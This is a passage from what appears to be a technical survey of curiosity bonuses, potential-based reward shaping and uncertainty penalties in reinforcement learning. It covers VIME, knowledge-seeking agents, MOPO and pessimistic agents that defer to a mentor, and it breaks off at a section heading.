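$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a)+\eta\,D\big(p(\theta\mid h,a,s')\,\Vert\,p(\theta\mid h)\big).$$

Here θ stands for the weights of a neural network that predicts the next state, and η sets how much the agent values learning. The exact belief about thousands of weights is intractable, so the method gives each weight its own normal distribution, with a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ. If a new observation changes these to μ′ᵢ and σ′ᵢ, the divergence (now in natural logarithms) is

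$$\frac12\sum_i\left[\Big(\frac{\sigma'_i}{\sigma_i}\Big)^2-1+2\ln\frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma'_i}+\frac{(\mu'_i-\mu_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}\right].$$

Because of the last term, a change in a weight counts for more if the agent was previously sure of that weight's value. Retraining the network after every observation would be slow, so Houthooft and colleagues estimate each change with a single step, based on the slope and curvature of the training objective. They train the network at intervals, on stored experience.

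VIME was tested on three tasks that give no reward until the agent succeeds: driving a car out of a valley, swinging a pole upright and making the half-cheetah run more than five units forwards. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their movements almost never succeeded. Agents given a bonus for the network's prediction error also did poorly, but agents using VIME reached the goal in most cases. In a harder task, a two-part swimming robot had to collect apples and avoid bombs. With VIME, it learned coordinated movements before it had received any useful feedback on how to swim. Adding random noise to the rewards did not improve performance, so the gains did not come just from disturbing the learning process.

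If the weight η was too high, the agent explored too much and neglected the task, although a wide range of values worked well for the car. Houthooft and colleagues also divide each bonus by a typical recent one. This keeps the bonus at a useful size early on, but a typical bonus then stays near η even when the agent is learning very little. They argue that this does no harm because the bonuses become nearly equal once the model is fully trained. That is true if every episode has the same length, but if reaching the goal ends the episode, even a constant bonus gives the agent a reason to delay.

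### The noisy television

Rewarding prediction error has a well-known weakness. Suppose a room contains a television that switches to a random channel whenever the agent presses a button. The agent can never predict the next picture, so the bonus keeps it pressing the button forever.

Information theory shows what the bonus gets wrong. If O is the next observation and Θ the unknown rules, then, given the agent's history and action,

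$$H(O)=I(O;\Theta)+H(O\mid\Theta).$$

The left-hand side is how surprised the agent expects to be. The first term on the right is the expected information gain, and the second is the randomness that would remain even if the agent knew all the rules. A television with eight equally likely channels produces 3 bits of surprise at every press. If the agent already knows the odds, the information gain is zero. Otherwise, it is rewarded for learning them, but the reward shrinks with each press until exploring the rest of the building yields more reward.

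This depends on a good belief model. If the agent's approximate belief keeps shifting because of noise, the agent receives a divergence reward for every shift, as with the alternating lever. None of the VIME tasks was built around such noise, so the experiments provide little evidence of how well the approximation handles it.

Random network distillation, which HyperX uses to measure novelty, avoids part of the problem by predicting fixed features of the current state instead of predicting the next state, so random switching among a few channels soon becomes familiar. But Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) point out in *BAMDP Shaping* that a television with an endless supply of new pictures could still hold the agent's attention. An agent could also earn information gain by learning facts about the pictures, even if those facts were irrelevant to its task.

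### Agents rewarded only for knowledge

A *knowledge-seeking agent* has gaining knowledge as its only goal, so seeking information can't distract it from another task. Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* proposed the first such agent as a fully autonomous alternative to AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises an external reward. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of such agents, says they are of interest because knowledge is objective, apart from the choice of possible worlds and a prior, whereas a reward signal is arbitrary.

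Orseau's original agent seeks observations to which it assigns a low probability. In a deterministic world, this is the same as seeking information, because the noise term in the equation above is zero. The two differ in a random world, and Orseau says in a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, that the agent "may stare at a detuned TV screen forever".

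Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, replace it with KL-KSA, which maximises expected information gain. Let ν be a possible environment, w(ν) the agent's belief in it, and ξ the mixture of all the environments, weighted by belief. The value of a policy π over the next m steps is

$$V^\pi=\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,D_m\big(\nu^\pi\,\Vert\,\xi^\pi\big),\qquad \xi=\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\nu,$$

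where D_m compares the probabilities that ν and ξ give to everything the agent might observe in those steps. The agent therefore looks for experiments on which its hypotheses disagree. If every hypothesis predicts the same static on the television, ν and ξ agree and watching is worth nothing.

The definition works for any countable set of environments and any prior. Orseau and colleagues focus on all environments that a computer program could simulate, including random ones, with a prior that favours simple programs. No computer could run such an agent exactly, so the results describe an idealised agent.

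The main result about KL-KSA is that it learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. Bayesian learning alone doesn't achieve this. For example, the mean-MDP agent that always pulls lever A learns to predict A accurately but never learns about B. A knowledge-seeking agent is rewarded for reducing its remaining uncertainty about B, so it has a reason to pull B too.

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) shows that both kinds of agent are strongly asymptotically optimal in deterministic computable environments, meaning that the value of their behaviour converges to the best achievable value with probability 1. "Value" here refers to knowledge, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent earns any task reward. As *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes, these agents don't have to balance exploration against exploitation,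 because they only explore.

Orseau and colleagues also show that KL-KSA avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, because a trapped agent can't run any more experiments. But this caution is limited, since an agent with little time left, or little left to learn, would lose almost nothing by entering a trap.

### What information is worth to a task

Most designers want knowledge only so far as it helps with a task. Lidayan and colleagues therefore divide the value of a hyper-state into two parts. Write V*(s, h) for the highest expected task reward from state s after history h, and h₀ for the history before the agent has learned anything. Then

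$$V^*(s,h)=\underbrace{V^*(s,h)-V^*(s,h_0)}_{\text{value of information}}+\underbrace{V^*(s,h_0)}_{\text{value of opportunity}}.$$

The value of opportunity is what the agent could expect to earn from its current position with its initial beliefs. The value of information is how much its experience has changed that expectation.

In their example, a caterpillar hatches on a weed that gives a reward of 21 per step. There is a 10% chance that a nearby bush gives 150 per step, and otherwise it gives nothing. Moving between the plants gives a reward of −5. With γ = 0.95, staying on the weed is worth 420 and trying the bush first is worth 600. A caterpillar that plans as if it would never learn anything values a move to the bush at 280, so it stays on the weed.

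Just before the caterpillar's first bite at the bush, the value of opportunity is 637. If the caterpillar finds food, it can expect 3,000, so the value of information is 2,363. If the bush is empty, it can go back to the weed and expect 394, so the value of information is −243. Learning that the bush is empty is still useful, because otherwise the caterpillar might stay there. The value is negative because the definition compares what the caterpillar expects now with what it expected when the bush might still have had food. On average the information is worth about 18, and this average can't be negative because the best achievable value is convex in the belief.

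Lidayan and colleagues use this division to explain what different bonuses do. Information gain and visit counts encourage the agent to increase the value of information, while a bonus for getting closer to a known goal reflects the value of opportunity. The variance bonus of Sorg and colleagues can reflect both. A bonus misleads the agent when it doesn't match the actual value. For example, an information gain bonus rewards a bit of information about random wallpaper patterns as much as a bit about where the food is, although only the second is useful to the caterpillar.

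### Potentials that depend on the whole history

A mismatch of this kind need not affect the agent's final behaviour if the bonus has the right form. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that a designer can safely add *potential-based shaping* to an MDP. The designer gives each state a potential and pays the agent the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one. Lidayan and colleagues extend this to potentials Φ that can depend on everything the agent has experienced, and so also on its belief:

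$$F(h_t)=\gamma\,\Phi(h_t)-\Phi(h_{t-1}).$$

When these bonuses are added up over k steps, nearly everything cancels:

$$\begin{aligned}\sum_{t=0}^{k-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(h_{t+1})-\Phi(h_t)\big]&=(\gamma\Phi_1-\Phi_0)+(\gamma^2\Phi_2-\gamma\Phi_1)+\dots+(\gamma^k\Phi_k-\gamma^{k-1}\Phi_{k-1})\\&=\gamma^k\Phi_k-\Phi_0,\end{aligned}$$

where Φₜ is short for Φ(hₜ). If Φ is bounded, the first remaining term goes to zero as k grows. Every way of exploring therefore receives the same total bonus, −Φ₀, so the bonus can't change which one is best.

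Their Theorem 4.2 states that this form is both sufficient and necessary for a guarantee in every BAMDP. The cancelling sum proves that it is sufficient. To prove that it is necessary, they take any bonus without this form and build a small environment in which it leads the agent to the wrong choice. On some step, the bonus must differ by an amount Δ from the closest thing it has to a potential difference. The agent chooses between that step and another one, and the task rewards differ by Δ/2 in the opposite direction, so the bonus outweighs the task reward.

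A bonus without this form is unsafe in at least one environment, but it may be harmless in the one the designer cares about. HyperX's bonuses don't have this form, which is why they need annealing. The theorem also assumes that the agent doesn't treat the bonus as evidence about its environment. This is easy to arrange in meta-reinforcement learning, because the training process can use the bonus while the agent sees only task rewards.

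An agent that never plans far enough ahead to see everything cancel can still be influenced. If its policy is the best for the next k steps of shaped reward, Lidayan and colleagues show that it loses at most

$$2\gamma^k\left(\Phi_{\max}+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}R_{\max}\right)$$

of task reward, where Φ_max and R_max are the largest possible sizes of the potential and the task reward. If γ = 0.95, Φ_max = 10 and R_max = 1, this is 0.34 for an agent that plans 100 steps ahead, but about 35 for one that plans ten. The guarantee is therefore weakest for short-sighted agents, which are also the ones a bonus could help the most.

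### Two arms and ten pulls

The first experiment tests Theorem 4.2 with meta-reinforcement learning. A recurrent neural network has ten pulls to divide between two arms, one of which gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%. The arms swap roles at random between tasks. Without a bonus, the network switches arms too often early in training and only gradually learns to stick with a good one.

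Lidayan and colleagues set the potential to the number of times the agent has pulled the first arm that paid out. Training with the resulting bonus lowered regret sooner and still converged to the best strategy. Regret is the expected reward lost by not always pulling the better arm. When they used the same count directly as a bonus, training converged to agents that stuck with the first winner for too long and never reached the best regret. Each result is an average over ten training runs.

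Switching from the worse arm to the better one gains 0.8 per pull in expected task reward. When the bonus is the plain count, one more pull of the first winning arm raises the bonus by 1 on that step and every later one, so the agent should never switch, even if that arm stops giving rewards. In the potential-based version, with γ = 0.8, the same pull raises the bonus by 0.8 at once, then lowers it by 0.2 on each later step and by 1 on the last, when the designer sets the potential to zero. Discounted back to the time of the pull, these reductions total exactly 0.8, cancelling the initial increase.

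### When the agent settles on a policy

In most reinforcement learning, the designer wants a single good policy for one MDP. The agent plays many episodes and its history carries over from each to the next, so the potential doesn't return to zero. For an episode of N steps that starts at time t, the bonuses add up to

$$\gamma^N\Phi_{t+N}-\Phi_t.$$

Only the first term depends on the policy, so an agent that maximises its shaped return (task reward plus bonus) could give up task reward to end every episode with a high potential.

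Theorem 4.3 rules this out if the potential is bounded and never falls. Such a potential eventually levels off, so for any ε, however small, there comes a time after which the agent's policy can gain no more than ε from it. No other policy can lower the potential, so if the agent's policy has the highest shaped return, it is then within ε of the best possible task return. The proof assumes that all episodes have the same length, so if one ends early, the designer has to add the remaining bonuses at the end.

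The theorem applies to any policy the agent reaches after this time that maximises the shaped return. It doesn't show that the learning algorithm will find one.

Lidayan and colleagues illustrate the result with 100 levers, only one of which gives a reward of 10. The potential is the number of different levers the agent has tried, which never falls and can't exceed 100. With γ = 0.9, the bonus for pulling a new lever is always 0.9 higher than for pulling an old one. The agent with this bonus tried more levers than an agent that explored through random actions alone, and still learned to pull the rewarding lever every time.

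They compared this with a bonus of ten times the entropy of the last ten pulls. That agent kept alternating between the right lever and others. Pulling ten different levers in a row would give a bonus of about 23 per pull (using natural logarithms), more than twice the reward from the right lever. This comparison is less direct than the one with two arms, because a smaller entropy bonus would have done less harm and a count of levers isn't the same quantity as the entropy of recent pulls.

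The third test, Mountain Car, compares three versions of one idea. A car in a valley has to back up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other. It loses 1 point per step, and an episode ends after 200 steps or when the car reaches the flag. The table shows the results, averaged over ten runs.

| Bonus | Effect on learning |
|---|---|
| Distance from the valley floor | Climbed further early in training, then learned to avoid the flag |
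| Potential set to the current distance | Kept the best policy unchanged but didn't help |
| Potential set to the greatest distance so far, smoothed | Learned to reach the flag sooner, without avoiding it later |

The plain bonus was four times the car's distance from the valley floor, so it outweighed the penalty whenever that distance exceeded 0.25 units. Reaching the flag ended the episode and the bonus. When the potential was the current distance, the car lost its bonus each time it rolled down, which Lidayan and colleagues suggest is why this potential didn't help. The greatest distance so far never falls, so the car loses little reward by rolling back when that is the potential. This maximum depends on the car's whole history, so a potential on states can't represent it.

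Lidayan and colleagues applied the same method to a small version of the noisy television problem. Eight states form a row, with the only reward at the far end. In two states near the start, an action labelled "watch TV" moves the agent to one of the two at random. An agent with a strong enough bonus for prediction error reliably learned to watch television. They replaced this bonus with two potentials, one for unfamiliar states and one for the best accuracy the agent's predictions had reached so far on a fixed set of transitions. The new agent didn't get stuck and reached the reward sooner than an agent with no bonus.

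However, they set the unfamiliarity values by hand, with zero at the start, higher values in the next three states, and the highest in the four states furthest from the start, including the rewarded one. The potential therefore increased roughly towards the reward. None of these four tests used a potential that measured the entropy of the agent's belief or any other form of information gain, so the tests don't show how well such a potential would work in practice.

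### Whether information gain meets the conditions

Lidayan and colleagues write that information gain is a natural example of a bounded potential that only rises, and they cite VIME. They also note that, without discounting, the fall in entropy is potential-based, with certainty, −H(b), as the potential. The lever example shows a problem with the first claim, because certainty fell when the second pull failed to pay and entropy rose from 0.72 bits to 1.

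Their theorem can fail as a result. Suppose lever A always gives a reward of 0.6, and lever B gives a reward of 1 on either 80% or 20% of pulls. B's true rate is 80%, but its first two pulls fail, which happens 4% of the time. The agent's probability that B's rate is 80% drops from 0.5 to 0.06. Each episode is now a single pull, and the agent earns 1 point for each bit by which the entropy of its belief falls.

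If B pays on the next pull, the belief rises to 0.2 and the entropy goes up by 0.40 bits. If it doesn't, the entropy goes down by 0.21 bits. Since B really pays 80% of the time, the average bonus is −0.28, and the total for B is about 0.52. Lever A pays 0.6 and leaves the belief unchanged. The policy with the highest shaped return therefore pulls A forever and loses 0.2 per episode compared with B. The bonus has discouraged a mistaken agent from finding out that it is mistaken. (By its own beliefs, the agent would expect a small positive bonus from B, as Jensen's inequality requires, but the theorem is about returns in the real MDP.)

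VIME uses the divergence instead of the fall in entropy, which has the opposite problem. The sum of all divergences so far never falls, so without discounting it could serve as a potential, but it isn't bounded. For the coin with an unknown bias, its expected value grows without limit, even though the gain from each flip shrinks. If the agent's model is wrong, the gain may not shrink at all. If lever B strictly alternated, each pull would bring an average of 0.5 in task reward plus 0.30 in bonus, which together exceed lever A's 0.6.

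For an agent that considers finitely many sets of rules, the entropy-based measure is bounded but can fall, while the other never falls but has no upper limit. A designer could fix the first as Lidayan and colleagues fixed distance in Mountain Car, by measuring certainty with the lowest entropy so far. In the example, B would then never earn a negative bonus, and the agent would have no reason to prefer A. However, an agent that corrected a confident mistake would earn nothing for it until it became more certain than it had ever been.

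The claim about entropy is exact only without discounting. With a discount factor below 1, the plain fall in entropy adds up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,(H_t-H_{t+1})=H_0-(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}H_t,$$

where Hₜ is the entropy at step t. The first term is the same for every policy, but the second is a charge for each step that the agent remains uncertain. If γ = 0.99, an agent that resolves 1 bit of uncertainty at once earns 1, while one that does so 100 steps later earns 0.37 and one that never does earns nothing. It may therefore give up some task reward to learn a useless fact, or to learn a useful one too early.

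The correct potential-based bonus is Hₜ − γHₜ₊₁. An agent that stays uncertain earns (1 − γ)H on each step, which adds up to the same total it would earn by learning immediately. This bonus satisfies the conditions of Theorem 4.2 if the entropy is bounded, so it doesn't change the Bayes-optimal way of exploring. But it doesn't satisfy the conditions of Theorem 4.3, because the entropy can rise.

### Potentials that change during training

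Researchers had already extended potential-based shaping in related ways. Lidayan and colleagues discuss Devlin and Kudenko's 2012 proof that potentials can vary over time, but note that it does not cover episodes. In 2015, Kim and colleagues proposed potentials for BAMDPs, but only for one Bayesian method and without proving that the shaping theorem still held. In 2016, Eck and colleagues defined potentials over beliefs about a hidden state to guide planning in POMDPs.

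In 2024, Forbes and colleagues changed the potential at the last step of each episode so that it cancels all the earlier bonuses. Lidayan and colleagues object that this doesn't suit potentials that measure information, since what an agent learns in one episode is still useful in the next.

Most deep reinforcement learning also does not meet the conditions of the proofs. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of methods whose rewards change as the agent learns, including curiosity bonuses and bonuses based on Bayesian uncertainty. The classical guarantee assumes a fixed potential, and Bahrpeyma examines when such guarantees still hold in systems that reuse stored experience, rescale rewards or learn from their own value estimates. Bahrpeyma says it is unresolved how the speed at which the reward changes relates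 to the stability of learning.

The first two practices matter because they can stop the sum from cancelling. Suppose an agent stores one step with a bonus computed from an old potential, and the next step with a bonus computed from a new one. The term that the first step adds for the state in between no longer equals the term that the second step subtracts, which leaves a remainder. Rescaling has the same effect if the scale changes from step to step. If a designer made VIME's bonus potential-based but kept dividing it by a typical recent value, the sum would no longer cancel exactly. The designer would have to keep the scale fixed, at least within each episode, and recompute stored bonuses whenever the potential changed.

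## Penalising uncertainty to make an agent cautious

Lidayan and colleagues looked for bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged. A designer who wants a cautious agent needs a reward that does change it, so that the agent gives up some possible task reward to stay near what it knows. The simplest way is to reverse the sign of a bonus such as the variance bonus:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a).$$

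Here u measures model uncertainty, and the positive number λ sets how strongly the agent avoids it.

As with the variance bonus, the effect depends on the agent planning with a fixed belief. An agent that anticipated its own learning might visit uncertain places early to get the penalty over with. The penalty therefore suits agents that will learn nothing more while they act.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

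In *offline* reinforcement learning, the agent learns a policy from a record of past states, actions and rewards, for example from a hospital or from human drivers. It cannot try anything out while learning, so it cannot use new observations to correct its mistakes.

Suppose an agent has one well-tested action worth 0.6 and twenty untested ones that are actually worth 0.4 each. Its estimates for the untested actions are right on average, but each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest of the twenty estimates will be about 0.77 on average. About 97% of the time, at least one exceeds 0.6, and the agent chooses the action it overestimates most. An agent that could experiment would try this action, receive 0.4 and correct its model, but an offline agent can't test its choice. If it subtracts twice the standard deviation from each untested estimate, it chooses an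 untested action only about 3% of the time.

(A Bayesian agent with the right prior would already have moved its estimates towards 0.4, so it wouldn't need a penalty to maximise its expected reward. An ordinary neural network fitted to the data makes no such correction.)

### A lower bound on the real return

*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) gave the penalty its standard form for this setting. Most earlier offline methods kept the policy close to the actions in the dataset. MOPO is designed to let the agent go beyond the data when the likely gain justifies the risk. It trains a model of the environment and penalises the agent for relying on the model where it might be wrong.

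Their argument starts from the difference between a policy's return in the model, Ĵ(π), and its return in the real environment, J(π). Imagine that the policy runs in the model for k steps and in the real environment after that. Increasing k by one replaces a single real transition with a modelled one, which changes the expected value of the next state by

$$G(s,a)=\mathbb E_{s'\sim\hat T(s,a)}[V(s')]-\mathbb E_{s'\sim T(s,a)}[V(s')],$$

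where T̂ is the model, T is the real environment and V is the policy's real value. Adding up these changes for every k gives

$$\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)=\mathbb E_{\pi,\hat T}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t+1}G(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The agent doesn't know V, but if rewards lie between 0 and r_max, V lies between 0 and r_max/(1 − γ). The size of G is therefore at most r_max/(1 − γ) times the largest difference between the probabilities that T̂ and T give to any set of next states. If u(s, a) is at least as large as that difference everywhere, and λ = γr_max/(1 − γ), then

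$$J(\pi)\;\ge\;\mathbb E_{\pi,\hat T}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t)-\lambda u(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big].$$

So the penalised return in simulation is a guaranteed minimum for the real return, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest minimum.

The same inequality limits how much the agent can lose by being cautious. Let ε(π) be the discounted total of u that a policy π accumulates in the model. The agent's chosen policy earns at least J(π) − 2λε(π) for every alternative π. If the model is accurate on the behaviour that produced the data, ε is small for that behaviour and the agent does nearly as well. The guarantee is weaker for policies that go further from the data.

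The theoretical λ is very large, like the coefficient in the variance-bonus theorem. With γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1, λ is 99, so an uncertainty of one percentage point reduces the reward by 0.99, which is almost the largest possible reward.

MOReL, a method from the same year, ends the simulated episode once uncertainty crosses a threshold. Yu and colleagues argue that a gradual penalty has the advantage of letting the agent take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states.

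### What the penalty actually measures

The guarantee holds only if u is never smaller than the model's true error, and we can't check this for states and actions that the fixed dataset doesn't cover. Yu and colleagues assume in their proof that u meets this condition, but their program uses a heuristic. They train several networks, each of which predicts an average next state and a standard deviation around it, and use the largest standard deviation as u.

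Researchers disagree about what kind of uncertainty this is. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, treats it as epistemic uncertainty, estimated from disagreement between the networks. *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) classifies it as aleatoric. This fits the formula better, because each standard deviation is one network's estimate of the noise. An action with random but well-understood results can therefore incur a penalty indefinitely, while an action incurs almost none if all the networks make the same wrong prediction with low estimated noise. MOReL instead uses the largest difference between the networks' average predictions, which does measure disagreement.

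Later methods changed only u. MOBILE (2023) samples possible next states to estimate uncertainty about the value that the agent is learning to predict, and penalises that uncertainty. *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that this sampling makes the penalty noisy, which disrupts training.

The basic method is still used. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines MOPO's penalty with another learning algorithm to train policies for real robots from recorded data. However, *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that MOPO often fails to reach expert performance even when the dataset contains it.

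### Uncertainty about the total reward

A penalty on every step can exaggerate the uncertainty about a whole plan. If an agent takes 100 steps and its estimate for each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, penalties of λ times the standard deviation add up to 10λ. But the errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the total is only 1, and a single penalty on the total would be λ. A bonus on every step exaggerates the uncertainty in the same way.

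Luis and colleagues therefore calculate the agent's uncertainty about the total directly. Each possible transition function p gives a policy π some value V_p(s), so a belief about p implies a belief about the value. The variance U(s) of this belief satisfies what they call an uncertainty Bellman equation:

$$U(s)=\gamma^2\Big(u(s)+\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi,\;s'\sim\bar p}\big[U(s')\big]\Big),$$

where p̄ contains the transition probabilities of the mean MDP. This is the usual equation for the value of a policy, with local uncertainty u in place of the reward and γ² in place of γ. U is therefore the policy's value in a second MDP with belief-based rewards. The local term is

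$$u(s)=\operatorname{Var}_{\bar p}\big[\bar V(s')\big]-\mathbb E_p\big[\operatorname{Var}_p[V_p(s')]\big],$$

where V̄ is the average of V_p under the belief. The first part is the spread of the next state's value in the mean MDP, which mixes ignorance with randomness. The second part removes the randomness that would remain if the agent knew p.

For example, an agent must pass two gates to reach a prize of 100, with no discounting (γ = 1). The first gate opens with probability 0.6 or 0.7 and the second with probability 0.4 or 0.5, and the agent considers both values for each gate equally likely. These probabilities come from an example by Luis and colleagues. At the second gate, the expected prize is 40 or 50, with a variance of 25. At the first gate, the expected prize is 24, 28, 30 or 35, with a variance of 15.7.

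An earlier equation by Zhou and colleagues gives 21.3, which is 36% too high. It adds 65% of the second gate's variance, which is 16.25, to 5.06 for uncertainty about the first gate. But when the agent has a 65% chance of getting through a gate, an error of 5 in the value behind it changes the value in front of it by only 3.25, so the variance is multiplied by roughly 0.65 squared. Luis and colleagues correct the excess by using a negative local reward, here −0.56, in place of the 5.06.

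The equation is exact if the agent's beliefs about different state-action pairs are independent and the agent never visits a state twice in an episode. If these conditions fail, the result can be negative, which is impossible for a variance. Luis and colleagues usually set negative local terms to zero.

### One coefficient, two behaviours

Luis and colleagues then choose the policy that maximises

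$$\bar Q(s,a)+\lambda\sqrt{U(s,a)},$$

where Q̄ is the average value of an action under the agent's belief and U is the variance of that value. A positive λ makes the agent explore, and a negative one makes it cautious. They use +1 when the agent can gather its own data and −1 when the dataset is fixed.

With λ = +1, they first tested the exact equation on two grids. In *DeepSea*, the agent moves down one row at every step and chooses between left and right. Each move to the right carries a small penalty, and the only reward is in the bottom right corner, so the agent finds it only by going right every time. The new equation led to lower regret than the equation by Zhou and colleagues on every grid size. It also beat posterior sampling. The second grid is a row of seven rooms. The agent starts in the middle, near a small reward, and there is another small reward in the left-most room and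 a large one in the right-most. The new equation beat posterior sampling here too, even though the agent could revisit states, which breaks one of the method's assumptions.

For robots, Luis and colleagues represent the belief with five neural networks, each with its own *critic*, a network that predicts how much reward an action will lead to. The local uncertainty from the theory was around 0.001, too small to learn from easily, so they replaced it with the variance among the critics' predictions, which gives an upper bound on U rather than its exact value. This version did best on four of six simulated control tasks, all with sparse rewards and a penalty for movement.

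Their earlier paper, *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (2023), describes how the bonus can fail. If rewards are rare, most critics learn to predict values near zero, so their predictions agree, the bonus disappears, and the agent stops exploring before it has found anything. Adding more networks did not always help.

Luis and colleagues set λ = −1 and used twelve datasets from simulated walking and hopping robots. The table gives average scores on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert. In the second column of scores, the agent is also cautious in another way, because it trains pairs of critics and always uses the lower estimate.

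| Penalty | Single critics | Lower of two critics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 70.7 |
| MOPO | 52.1 | 66.8 |
| Disagreement between critics | 55.8 | 72.7 |
| Disagreement carried back through the uncertainty equation | 70.4 | 70.2 |

With a single critic, the uncertainty penalty adds more than 20 points. But an agent without the penalty does just as well if it uses the lower of two critics' estimates. MOPO normally uses two critics too, so its results don't come from the penalty alone.

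Using two sources of caution can also make an agent too cautious. When Luis and colleagues added the second critic to the uncertainty equation, the score on one of the hopping datasets fell from 107 to 94. They think a weaker penalty would have worked better there, although results on that dataset varied a lot between runs. CBOP, which combines value estimates by approximate Bayesian inference, had the highest average score of the methods they compared, at 79.3.

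Choosing λ is harder in the situations offline learning is meant for. Luis and colleagues could test MOPO's λ in a simulator before settling on 1, whereas a hospital cannot try several levels of caution on its patients.

Excessive caution can also perpetuate itself. A designer might deploy a cautious policy and later retrain it on the data it collected. That data contains nothing about the options the policy avoided, so the agent's uncertainty about them stays high and it keeps avoiding them, even if they are safe.

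### Planning for the worst plausible model

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, propose an idealised agent that addresses this problem by asking for help. Its caution comes from a worst case instead of a penalty. The agent ranks all its models of the world by their probability under its current belief, and keeps the most probable ones until together they exceed a fixed share β. It then follows the policy with the best worst-case value:

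$$\pi^\beta=\arg\max_\pi\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal M^\beta}V_\nu^\pi,$$

where 𝓜^β is the set of models it has kept. If four models have probabilities 0.60, 0.25, 0.12 and 0.03, the agent keeps two of them when β = 0.8 and three when β = 0.95. This is the reverse of BOSS, whose planner could choose the most favourable of its sampled models.

Penalising the standard deviation can lead to choices that maximising the worst case would rule out. Suppose one action always gives 0.5 and another gives either 0.6 or 1, with equal probability. The second has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so with λ = 2 it scores 0.4 and the agent rejects it, although it is better in both cases. Its worst case is 0.6, so Cohen and Hutter's agent would choose it. However, the worst case does not depend on how probable each model in the set is, or on any model outside the set. In the example with four models,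 a disaster that only the fourth predicts has no influence until β reaches 0.97.

Pessimism discourages exploration, so at each step the agent can let a mentor choose the action. The mentor may be a person or a policy known to be safe. To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It defers if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. For example, if all values lie between 0 and 1 and the margin is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, a difference of 0.4 gives a 20% chance of deferring. The agent also defers whenever its own worst-case value is zero.

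Cohen and Hutter prove that the value of the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's, while the probability of deferring goes to zero. The proof relies on the models' predictions becoming accurate for what the agent actually does, but they need not become accurate for actions it avoids. The agent can therefore learn that a feared option is safe if the mentor chooses it, but may never learn this if the mentor doesn't.

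The safety theorem covers events that have never happened before. With a suitable set of models, the designer can choose β so that, with probability as close to 1 as desired, the agent never causes such an event for the first time. The designer only has to assume a limit on how complicated the events are to describe, and doesn't have to know which ones to worry about.

This is possible because a model can match the true model of the world except that all rewards stop once some event E has happened. The two models make the same predictions until E happens, so no evidence before then can favour one over the other. If β is high enough, the model in which rewards stop stays in the agent's set. Any action that would certainly cause E is then worth nothing in the worst case, so the agent either does something else or asks the mentor.

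The required pessimism can be extreme. If the changed model has a prior probability of one in a million, and the designer accepts a 1% chance that it drops out of the set, this argument requires β to be about 1 − 10⁻⁸. Cohen and Hutter also note an earlier experiment in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. The theorem covers every kind of unprecedented event, so the agent is as unlikely to be the first to cure a disease as it is to cause a new kind of disaster. The theorem doesn't protect against a mentor who causes a disaster, and the true environment has to be among the agent's models. No one could run the agent exactly, because its calculations are intractable.

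### Forbidding a move instead of pricing it

In a small environment, a designer can calculate exactly which moves are safe. *A Simple Integration of Epistemic Logic and Reinforcement Learning* (Engesser, Le Marre and colleagues, 2025) uses a 7 × 7 wumpus world with two hidden wumpuses and no pits. The agent starts in one corner and has to reach the opposite one. It can smell a wumpus on any neighbouring square, earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for walking into a wumpus.

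Their agent's belief is a list of facts, such as "there is no smell here", instead of a probability distribution. A logic program combines these facts with the rules of the game, and a *shield* blocks any move onto a square unless the agent can prove there is no wumpus on it. Unlike a penalty, which a large enough reward can outweigh, the shield blocks these moves regardless of the reward.

Engesser and colleagues trained each version of the agent ten times, for about 30,000 episodes. The shielded agent never walked into a wumpus and had the highest score for successes minus deaths, but it took more steps to reach the goal. Another agent, which earned an extra 0.01 for each new smell, died less often than the ordinary agent but did not improve as much as the shielded one. With both methods, the agent needed slightly fewer steps than with the shield alone but scored slightly lower.

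If there is a smell at the start, the agent cannot prove that either neighbouring square is safe, so the shield stops it from ever moving. This happens in 91 of the 1,081 possible arrangements, or about 8%. Staying put is the right decision there, since either move has just over a 50% chance of being fatal and the reward for success is no larger than the penalty for death. But the shield would also block a move with a 1% risk, even if it were the only way to the goal. The shield also depends on the agent having correct rules. If there were a third wumpus that the agent didn't know about, some of its proofs could be wrong.

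### Cautious scores for a language model's reasoning

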